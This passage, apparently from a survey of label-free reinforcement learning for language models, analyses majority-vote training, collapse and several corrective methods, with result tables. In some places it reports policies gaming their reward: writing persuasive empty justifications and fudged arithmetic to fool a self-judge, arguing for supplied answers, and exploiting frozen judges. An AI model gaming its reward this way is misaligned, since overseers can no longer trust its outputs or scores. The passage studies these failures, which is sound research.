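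For comparison, they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. These are the estimated cosines with the true update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30% of the rewards wrong, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, while random flips did not change its direction. Majority voting on the same responses got 7.5% of the rewards wrong, and its update had an estimated cosine of 0.997 with the correct direction.

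Confidence rewards did less well, as this account predicts, because they favour the same kind of response on every question. Intuitor's cosine was 0.902 on this model, and 0.969 after correcting for response length. On the two Llama models, the corrected cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79. The length and repetition failures of confidence rewards are also errors shared across many questions.

### Where known answers stay ahead

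Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, 256 per step, once with majority votes and once with known answers. At the start, the majority-vote update had a misdirection of 0.43 and a cosine of 0.93 with the known-answer update. By step 20, these had improved to 0.24 and 0.97.

Majority-vote training corrected some answers on questions outside the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% that changed from wrong to right between two sets of samples from the same model. Three of the 68 initially correct majority answers became wrong.

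Training on known answers still produced a better model than majority-vote training. On all of MATH-500, voting raised single-attempt accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from known answers. But voting raised maj@64 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for known answers. Voting mostly taught the policy to give its existing majority answer more often, as the sharpening theorem predicts, and corrected comparatively few wrong majority answers.

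Doubling the number of questions per step didn't clearly close the gap. The remaining difference probably comes from the way small errors accumulate over many updates, which a comparison of single updates can't show.

### From single updates to long runs

The two accounts cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues show why an early update can be right even when many of its labels are wrong. Their runs lasted 26 steps, whereas collapse in the other runs typically took hundreds. A policy that answers 1 to everything makes the same error on nearly every question, so the errors no longer cancel out as they did at the start.

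Between steps 3 and 11, the errors from different steps were already slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the known-answer updates. If those values stayed constant, the accumulated error would in the long run be roughly a tenth of the accumulated useful signal. That is too little to cause collapse, so the errors must become more aligned as training continues.

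Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism for this and for the effect of dataset size. The model has $N$ questions with two possible answers each. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to question $i$. It depends partly on a parameter that affects only that question and partly on one that shifts the answers to all questions together, such as a preference for a particular number. With three samples per question, the average change is

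$$\dot z_i = \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)}_{\text{own sharpening}} + \underbrace{\eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle}_{\text{shared drift}}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the first answer, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. A question's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets signal from every question.

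If half the questions lean towards each answer, the average is zero and there is no shared drift. Sampling noise soon creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as most questions are undecided, with probabilities between 21% and 79%. Once most are more decided than that, the imbalance shrinks. Adding questions slows each question's own sharpening but not the shared drift, so the imbalance has longer to grow. Above a critical number of questions, it flips the questions that lean towards the minority answer, and every question gets the same answer.

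In one series of simulations, the critical number was about 536. With larger sets, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance when there are two answers. The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold, between 128 and 512, isn't evidence for the theory, because the critical number depends on $\lambda$, and Ding chose its value. Other values gave critical numbers from 60 to 5,750.

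Better evidence comes from a small Transformer that Ding trained to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. It collapsed more often when it had more training questions or started out less certain. A version that couldn't shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed, and restoring that ability brought collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting collapse from a network's untrained state. It predicted that one network would be stable because it started with almost no undecided questions, but that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test the theory on pretrained language models.

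Two of Shafayat and colleagues' results fit this mechanism. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data, even when they used vote share rather than known answers to choose the questions. The model's answers to easy questions already agree more when training starts. Training was also stable when the original model supplied all the pseudo-labels in advance, since fixed labels can't drift towards one shared answer. The model may learn more slowly from fixed labels, though. Wilson and colleagues found that, by step 20, labels from the original model delivered 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for labels from the current policy, although the two sets were almost equally accurate.

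The accounts seem to disagree about small question sets. Wilson and colleagues warn that voting should fail if training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate. But a policy that He and colleagues trained 600 times on each of 32 questions didn't collapse, even with almost every label wrong. Cancellation within an update can't be the reason, because 32 questions are too few. On the three models for which Wilson and colleagues estimated this threshold, the shared signal outweighed the question-specific part only in batches of more than 37 to 66 questions.

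Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, based on a similar run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all rollouts for a question agree, their advantages are zero and the question stops affecting the policy. Repeating a question does make a wrong label push the policy in the same direction each time, as Wilson and colleagues fear, but only until the vote is unanimous, which happens quickly with a small set. A large set keeps supplying questions on which rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing the policy towards a common answer.

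The gains from 32 wrongly labelled questions remain unexplained. They may come from learning to stop and state an answer, as some of TTRL's gains on easy problems may have. In the known-answer run on Qwen3-4B-Base, a third of the responses at the first step had no readable final answer. No published experiment seems to have checked whether this explains the gains. A simple test would be to compare accuracy before and after training, counting only responses that reach an answer.

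## Keeping a wrong consensus from taking hold

Many methods try to stop majority voting from reinforcing a wrong answer. Drawing more samples fixes a vote that went wrong by chance, but the problem is harder when the policy itself favours the wrong answer. The length of testing also matters, because majority-vote training with He and colleagues' most stable settings collapsed only after about 1,000 updates. A method that is still stable after 200 updates may therefore collapse later.

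### Rewarding unusual reasoning

Majority voting gives the same reward to every response with the winning answer, so the policy can settle on a single way of reaching it. EVOL-RL, from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keeps the majority answer as the target but pays more for unusual reasoning. A separate model turns each trace into a vector, which lets the program measure how similar two traces are. The novelty of response $i$ is

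$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac12(\bar s_i + m_i),$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other responses on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other response. The program rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote. With $\tilde u_i$ as the rescaled value, the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{majority answer} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{any other answer} \\ -1 & \text{no readable answer.}\end{cases}$$

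EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for uncertain token choices and loosens GRPO's clipping for responses that training makes more likely.

Under plain voting, a question stops affecting the policy once all its rollouts agree. EVOL-RL also rewards novelty, so the policy keeps learning to vary its reasoning even when they agree. For example, if four agreeing rollouts have novelty scores of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, their rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which GRPO converts into advantages of −1.21, −0.73, +0.73 and +1.21.

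Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training questions without their answers. Each cell gives pass@1, the accuracy of single attempts, followed by pass@16:

| Test | Before training | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
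| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 37.2 / 88.7 |

TTRL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16 on four of the five tests, while EVOL-RL raised both on all five. The GPQA pass@16 figures mean little, because random guessing among four options would score 99%.

The novelty reward is only part of the explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained on MATH-500 without it, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 27.0%. When they trained on AIME 2024 itself, removing the novelty reward lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing the uncertainty bonus lowered it by 9.5.

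On any one question, EVOL-RL still reinforces the majority answer. If novelty scores average one half and every response has a readable answer, a minority response can earn a positive advantage only when the majority answer has less than a sixth of the votes. Zhou and colleagues prove that a novelty bonus spreads the policy over several correct solutions, but their proof assumes a reward based on correctness. If the majority answer is wrong, the same bonus would encourage several ways of reaching that wrong answer.

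Even so, EVOL-RL's majority-vote accuracy kept climbing after TTRL's had levelled off, so it did correct some wrong majorities, probably indirectly, through what the policy learned on other questions. In each run, variety first fell as sharply as with TTRL, then recovered, and accuracy settled at a higher level.

### Giving every answer some credit

*RESTRAIN* (2025) treats every answer in the group as a possible target instead of committing to one pseudo-label. It gives common answers more weight, and penalises overconfident responses and groups with little agreement.

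Suppose that four of eight rollouts end in 15, three in the correct answer, 12, and one in 9. With weights proportional to votes, 12 would count for 3/8 instead of nothing, which limits the damage from a close vote. But 15 still counts for more than 12, so a stable wrong majority keeps its advantage. The penalty for low agreement doesn't affect such a majority, and a penalty for overconfidence applies equally to confident answers that are right. The method should therefore slow a wrong majority down but not reliably reverse it. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) left RESTRAIN out of their experiments in *Dual Consensus* because its code was not public.

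### Taking the label from somewhere else

Co-rewarding scores responses against pseudo-labels from a different source. In one version, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the target for responses to the other. This can expose an error that depends on the wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong majority answer for both wordings.

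In the other version, the labels come from the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the policy at every update, it takes about 69 updates to absorb half of any lasting change in the policy. This delay makes the policy's new mistakes less likely to be reinforced, but the teacher eventually learns them too, and it starts with all the original model's mistakes.

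Dual Consensus, the method from Du and colleagues, changes the model instead of the question. The policy first answers 16 times as usual. The program then copies the policy and gives the copy one training step on those responses with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unlearn}} = -\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of a token. This step mainly suppresses tokens that the copy was confident about. The copy answers 16 more times, and the program discards it. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two rounds, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

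$$S(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

An answer needs support in both rounds to score well. Responses that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1. If the first round had a different majority answer, responses with that answer get 0.5. Here is a case in which the second round corrects the first:

| Final answer | First round | After unlearning | $S(a)$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
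| 12 (correct) | 4 | 5 | 0.28 | 1 | +1.41 |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scattered errors | 4 | 9 | lower | 0 | −1.41 |

The advantages are for the first-round responses, the only ones that Dual Consensus trains on when agreement is low. Here, training reinforces the correct answer and neither reinforces nor discourages 15. But because the outvoted answer earns half the reward, it still gets a positive advantage whenever fewer first-round responses match the new pseudo-label than end in scattered errors. If only two responses had ended in 12 and six in scattered errors, training would have reinforced 15 as well.

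Dual Consensus can overturn a stable wrong majority if unlearning weakens the wrong answer much more than the right one. Du and colleagues prove that their vote finds the correct answer under this assumption. But the unlearning loss depends only on confidence, so when the majority is right, unlearning suppresses the right answer. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fails when both rounds agree on a wrong answer.

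They trained three models on about 14,000 competition problems. These are average accuracies on eight benchmarks:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| TTRL | 27.8% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding, rephrased questions | 30.6% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| Co-rewarding, slow teacher | 29.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4% | 47.4% | 50.9% |
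| GRPO with known answers | 31.5% | 47.8% | 53.5% |

On the Qwen models, both kinds of second vote improve on TTRL by a point or less. The two-stage vote accounts for little of this gain. When Du and colleagues chose labels by ordinary majority but kept the rest of the method, the 8B model's average on five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. It fell to 53.4% when they always trained on the second-round responses, instead of only when agreement was high.

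These runs lasted two passes through the data, or about 220 updates. TTRL didn't collapse on the Qwen models in that time either, so the comparison provides little evidence about preventing collapse. In longer runs by Wang and colleagues, the rephrasing version of Co-rewarding beat TTRL in only two of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and did worse in 23.

### Making smaller updates when the vote is split

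PC-Dr.DPO, from Wang and colleagues, accepts the pseudo-label but adjusts how strongly the policy learns from it. It replaces GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. One response in each pair, the winner, matches the pseudo-label, and the other doesn't. Let $g$ be the amount by which the winner's log-probability has risen since the last round of sampling, minus the same change for the loser. The policy's current preference for the winner is $\nu = \sigma(0.1\,g)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so $\nu$ is 0.5 when neither has gained on the other. For a question $x$ with $N$ pairs, the loss is

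$$\mathcal L_x = -\beta_x \log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \nu_i^{1/\beta_x}\Big), \qquad \beta_x = 2\kappa_x,$$

where $\kappa_x$ is the share of rollouts with the most frequent answer.

A split vote makes $\beta_x$ small, which shifts weight towards pairs whose winner the policy already prefers. The policy has less to learn from those pairs, so the update shrinks. For two pairs with preferences of 0.8 and 0.4 and otherwise similar gradients, the update is about 23% smaller when the leading answer's share is 25% instead of 100%.

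The effect must often be much weaker than that. At the first gradient step of each round, the policy has not changed since it sampled the responses, so $\nu$ is 0.5 for every pair and all pairs have equal weight, whatever the vote. The vote share can matter only at later steps in the round.

None of this can correct a stable wrong majority, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it can. A decisive wrong vote has a high $\kappa_x$, so the policy learns from it with the least caution.

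Another part of the method reduces forgetting but could also protect a wrong answer. When all rollouts for a question agree, the program stores them. If a later vote picks a different answer, the policy trains on the stored responses instead, even if their shared answer is wrong. Removing this part lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Six of the 24 were ties, including two on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed. The smaller models rarely find the correct answer on that benchmark.

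The best evidence that PC-Dr.DPO delays collapse comes from 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. After 80 passes, or roughly 3,400 updates, TTRL had lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 53.6% to 46.0%, while PC-Dr.DPO had raised it to 64.7%. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL and rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO.

### Intervening while answers still compete

A correct answer often gets some votes early in training before it disappears. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual MATH-500 problems while training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with TTRL. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training.

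Their method, TTRL-Guard, watches each question's *flip rate*, the fraction of the last five steps in which the majority answer changed. It then intervenes in three ways:

- While the majority keeps changing, the question counts for less in the update. Its weight is at most $1 - 0.5f$, where $f$ is the flip rate.
- When the flip rate is above 0.3, answers other than the majority also earn a small reward if they have at least a quarter of the responses.
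- If a question once had competing answers but now has a clear majority, training skips it 70% of the time.

Lin and colleagues describe the weight in the first intervention as multiplying the reward, but dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO would cancel that multiplication. The weight has an effect only because their final formula also applies it to the loss.

The minority reward enters through a second GRPO loss, which makes up at most 30% of the total. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and that of 32 responses, 16 answer 15, ten answer 12, and six give other answers. Plain voting gives the correct responses an advantage of −1 and those answering 15 an advantage of +1. With the second loss at 30%, these become −0.26 and +0.50, so training still moves towards the wrong answer, but more slowly. The correct answer can gain when the wrong answer is barely ahead, but the minority reward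 does not protect it if fewer than eight responses give it.

Skipping a settled question also freezes its current answer, whether right or wrong. Lin and colleagues themselves say that the minority reward delays the point at which the wrong answer takes over, which gives the policy more time to correct itself.

Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose in all three models they tested:

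| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, which amounts to two or three of 30 problems.

The change looks larger on individual problems. With Llama on MATH-500, accuracy fell substantially on 60.2% of problems under TTRL, compared with 28.0% under TTRL-Guard. But the 60.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 52.1% final accuracy that Lin and colleagues report for TTRL. The size of each category of problem and the average change within it imply a final accuracy of at most about 31%. The reported accuracy may come from a better checkpoint than the last one.

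They also report that TTRL "learned" only 0.2% of the problems, but they count a problem as learned only if its accuracy started below 15%, so one that went from 20% to 100% wouldn't count.

Training lasted 30 passes through MATH-500, or about 1,900 batches of eight questions, which is long enough for a meaningful test. The model still got substantially worse at more than a quarter of the problems. TTRL-Guard works best when the model starts with an accuracy between 30% and 70%. Lin and colleagues warn that its settings may need tuning for each dataset, which would normally require some known answers.

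### Adding a few known answers

The methods described so far add no direct evidence about which answers are correct. JURY-RL gets this evidence from an outside proof checker, which tests the majority's answer. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of known answers instead.

It trains on the labelled questions with ordinary rewards and on selected unlabelled questions with majority votes. To select them, it records each question's pass rate in every pass through the data. For a labelled question, this is the share of correct rollouts. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority. The list of pass rates up to pass $t$ forms the question's learning curve, $T_q = (P_q^{(1)}, \dots, P_q^{(t)})$. TraPO compares it with $\bar T$, the average curve of the labelled questions and any unlabelled ones it has already accepted:

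$$\text{similarity}(q) = \frac{T_q \cdot \bar T}{\lVert T_q\rVert\,\lVert \bar T\rVert}.$$

After five passes on labelled questions alone, training also includes the unlabelled questions whose similarity is in the top tenth or at least 0.5.

A stable wrong majority can pass this test easily. For example, the average labelled pass rate might rise over five passes from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. A question on which every rollout gives the same wrong answer has a pass rate of 1 throughout, and its similarity to that curve is 0.97. Even a curve that falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 0.85. Most curves score as similar because the measure does not depend on a curve's height and pass rates are never negative.

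The selection did help in practice. When Yang and colleagues limited training to 30% of the unlabelled questions, TraPO's choice gave an average accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 39.7% for a random choice. The full results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, were:

| Training questions | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best unsupervised reward (self-certainty) | 38.3% |
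| 1,000 labelled | GRPO | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best mixture without selection | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | GRPO | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | GRPO | 45.5% |

With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO beat the best unsupervised method, which used 45,000 questions, by 4.3 points. The labelled questions alone account for 1.1 of those points. Adding the unlabelled questions contributed the other 3.2, almost as much as they would have contributed with labels.

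Unlike the other methods here, TraPO also trains on labelled questions, whose known answers keep correcting the policy independently of the vote. What the policy learns from them can change a wrong majority on an unlabelled question, but only if it is relevant to that question.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unsupervised training collapsed within tens of updates, while TraPO kept improving much as training with known answers did. But the gain was small. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, TraPO raised the model's mathematics average from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.5% for TTRL, which used no labels.

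## Letting a model judge the reasoning

A language model can read a response and judge whether it is right, without a known answer or other responses that agree. Unlike a vote, which compares only final answers, the judge can also consider the working. The training program puts the question and the response into a prompt and asks the judge for a verdict. The reward is either a score the judge writes out or the probability it gives to the word "yes".

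### Scores out of five

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write responses and score them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 example evaluations whose scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for direct preference optimization, and the updated model repeated the process.

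After two rounds of this, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. The scoring prompt may be part of the reason, because its criteria are relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none of them directly measures whether the answer is correct. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the poor results in mathematics and has the model judge individual steps instead.

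### Asking whether the answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask that question directly. Their method, RLME, shows the judge the problem, the full solution and the extracted final answer, followed by "Is the answer correct?" The reward for response $y$ to problem $x$ is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "yes":

$$r = \log P_{\text{judge}}(\text{yes} \mid x, y).$$

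The basic version of RLME uses one question and one judge, the current policy. With several questions or judges, RLME takes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the desired replies, with fixed weights.

On GSM8K, this reward raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a run with known answers. Some of the gain probably came from better formatting, since the prompt tells the judge to count an unreadable answer as wrong. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as the current policy as the judge. Changing the judge mattered less than changing the model being trained, although accuracy eventually fell with two of the outside judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

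It also fell with self-judging when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer. The policy learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered food worth $15 and needs $18 for free delivery. The policy gave the answer as 12 before showing any working, added up the prices to get 18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Averaging the log-probabilities of four different judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

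Giving the judge the known answer on 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and 1% worked almost as well. So few answers may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for an empty but persuasive solution and 0.90 for an honest one. The empty solution then gains about 0.1 in reward. When the judge has the known answer, the probability for an empty solution with a wrong answer might drop to 0.0001, compared with 0.99 for a correct solution, so the empty solution loses about 9.2. A loss of 9.2 on 1% of questions roughly cancels a gain of 0.1 on the others. If the reward were the plain probability, the total loss would be only about a ninth of the total gain. This might also be why checking 10% of answers did not reliably help Gadetsky and colleagues, whose scorer gave rewards between 0 and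 1.

The wording of the judge's question also affects what the policy learns. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in each training problem and a random answer in each test problem. Policies trained on known answers, or on the question about correctness, learned to argue for whatever answer the problem supplied. When they instead asked the judge whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the policy mostly ignored the false answer and scored over 80%.

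A reward based on known answers can also include questions about other qualities of a response. Rentschler and Roberts started with a reward for matching known answers and added questions about whether the response relied on the supplied text. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, where the text contradicts common knowledge. But average accuracy on eight reading tests fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because the score on DROP halved.

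### Why a judgement can beat a vote

Whether a judge helps on a particular question depends on how it treats right and wrong responses to that question. Let $a$ be the share of correct responses, $t$ the average reward for correct ones and $f$ the average for wrong ones. The group average is $at + (1-a)f$. Subtracting it leaves average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, of

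$$\text{correct: } (1-a)(t-f), \qquad \text{wrong: } -a(t-f).$$

Training therefore favours correct responses whenever $t > f$, however rare they are. If a vote picks a wrong answer, $t$ is 0 and $f$ is positive, so the update always favours incorrect responses.

Of the eight rollouts in the group, two end in the correct answer, 12, four end in 15, and one each ends in 9 and 20. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for 12, 0.5 for 15 and 0.1 for the others, the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.31 and those ending in 15 get +0.10. A majority vote would give the correct rollouts −1 and those ending in 15 +1. But the judge may make the same mistake as the solver. If it scores the reasoning for 15 higher than the reasoning for 12, it does no better than the vote.

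A judge is more likely to help when checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, four numbers can form 7,680 expressions, counting different orders, operations and placements of brackets, but checking one expression takes only three operations. Checking offers less of an advantage for arithmetic word problems, because the obvious way to check a solution is to solve the problem again.

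### The Countdown experiment

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model being trained wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its yes-or-no answer was the reward. For comparison, they also trained with rewards based on the average log-probability of the response (which they call trajectory-level entropy) and on a program that evaluated each expression.

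Self-judging gave much higher accuracy than the log-probability reward on both models. Around update 200, the share of verdicts that agreed with the program dropped, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the judge. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it appears, because the share of correct verdicts also depends on how often the policy is right:

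| | Correct solutions | Correct ones approved ($t$) | Wrong ones approved ($f$) | Correct verdicts | $t - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective judge, weak policy | 20% | 60% | 30% | 68% | 30 points |
| Lenient judge, better policy | 60% | 98% | 90% | 63% | 8 points |

In this made-up example, the second judge approves almost everything and is still right 63% of the time. The better evidence in the experiment is that the true success rate kept rising, because the policy would have learned nothing from a judge that approved everything.

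He and colleagues also tried two wordings of the request for a verdict. Only one worked with the 1.7B base model, but both worked with the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model started above 60%, already higher than the base model reached after training, and ended above 80%.

He and colleagues present this as an external reward, which should stay reliable as the policy improves. The results support a narrower claim, that a model's judgement can be a better reward than its confidence when checking is easy. A program that checked the arithmetic would not have become less accurate at update 200, and its verdicts would not depend on the wording of a prompt. The model's judgement was also compared with a reward that had led to repetition in He and colleagues' own tests. Self-certainty, which kept working for longer in those tests, would have been a harder comparison.

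### When the judge changes with the policy

If the model that writes the reasoning shares its weights with the judge, every update to the writer also changes the judge. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that the writer and judge may adapt to each other while performance measured by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this effect by training Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers, using GPT-5's verdicts as the standard of correctness. The model's own verdicts matched GPT-5's in 84.8% of cases, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised its share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. They then repeated the training after reversing some of the correct verdicts. Reversing 5% of them cut the gain from 2.3 points to 0.3, and reversing 15% turned it into a loss of 13.3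 points.

Most of that loss came from feedback between the two roles. Two runs began with the same update, which used verdicts after 15% of the correct ones had been reversed. One run then kept using the model as its own judge as it trained, while the other used a frozen judge. Over the next two rounds, the share of good answers fell another 12.8 points in the first run and 0.1 points in the second.

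Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between frozen and changing judges, perhaps because their judge was already fairly accurate on GSM8K. Freezing the judge doesn't stop exploitation. SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 were frozen in their experiments, and Zhao and colleagues found that a policy learned to exploit a frozen copy that measured self-certainty.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

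A judge from a different model family may not share the policy's mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, don't ask such a model for a verdict. They reward text that it finds probable. If $\pi$ is the policy and $q$ the other model, the average reward in the version that scores whole responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log q(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel q).$$

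The second term pulls the policy towards the other model, so Gorbett and Shirazi describe the method as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The first term rewards the policy for becoming less varied. If $q$ gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that matches those probabilities gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always writes the first response gets −0.69. A penalty for drifting from the original policy could limit this loss of variety, but Gorbett and Shirazi set its weight to zero.

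They trained small models on 5,000 open-ended instructions, scoring each token separately, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare responses before and after. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained model's win rate over the untrained one depended on which model supplied the probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A model with random weights | 55.8% |
| The original Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.0% |
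| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.0% |

More capable models generally gave better results, which is consistent with distillation. This also suggests that the method helps less when the policy is already stronger than any available judge.

Probable text can be false. Before training, one model responded that it did not know who first sang lead for the band Starship. After training, it answered the same question with an invented history of the band. Gorbett and Shirazi did not train on mathematics, where a wrong solution written in a familiar style could also score well.

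*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests other models' opinions in mathematics by fine-tuning a policy on its own solutions that match the answer other models agree on. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this added 4.5 points on problems like those used in training, compared with 1.5 points when the solutions had to match the policy's own majority answer. For a 7B policy, matching the other models' answer added 8.5 points on MATH-500, slightly less than the 9.0 points from matching the policy's own majority.

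### Training the solver and the checker together

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, keep a single model but train it to check solutions as well as write them. Each update on a question has four parts:

1. The policy writes 32 solutions, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The policy checks up to eight solutions with that answer. If half or more of the verdicts are "incorrect", training skips the question.
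3. The policy also checks a solution with the rarest answer, the same number of times. It earns a reward for approving the majority answer and rejecting the rare one.
4. Whenever a verdict is "incorrect", the policy writes revised solutions, which earn a reward if they match the pseudo-label.

A checker trained to approve majority answers can still learn to reject a wrong one. The majority is right on most questions, so the checker can learn what sound reasoning looks like on those and apply it to the rest. This doesn't help it detect a misconception that produces wrong majorities on many questions.

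With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the checker went from rejecting about 22% of wrong solutions to rejecting nearly 50%, so it still approved about half of them. It rejected only about 5% of correct solutions. In the earlier notation, $t-f$ grew from 17 to 45 points.

If 70 of 100 majority answers are correct, a filter that discards 5% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones leaves 66.5 correct and 15 wrong. About 82% of the remaining answers are then correct. Pan and colleagues report a rise to 88%. The difference could come from better majority answers or from combining several verdicts on each question.

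They trained on MATH for two passes. These are Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average accuracies over three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, first without and then with a chance to check and revise:

| Method | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| CoVerRL without training the checker | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
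| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

Practice at checking and revising helps even without the filter, and the filter adds 2.3 points to first attempts. CoVerRL also used looser clipping than TTRL, which may explain some of its lead. Two passes are too few to show that CoVerRL prevents collapse, since Shafayat and colleagues saw majority voting on MATH fail only after more than two.

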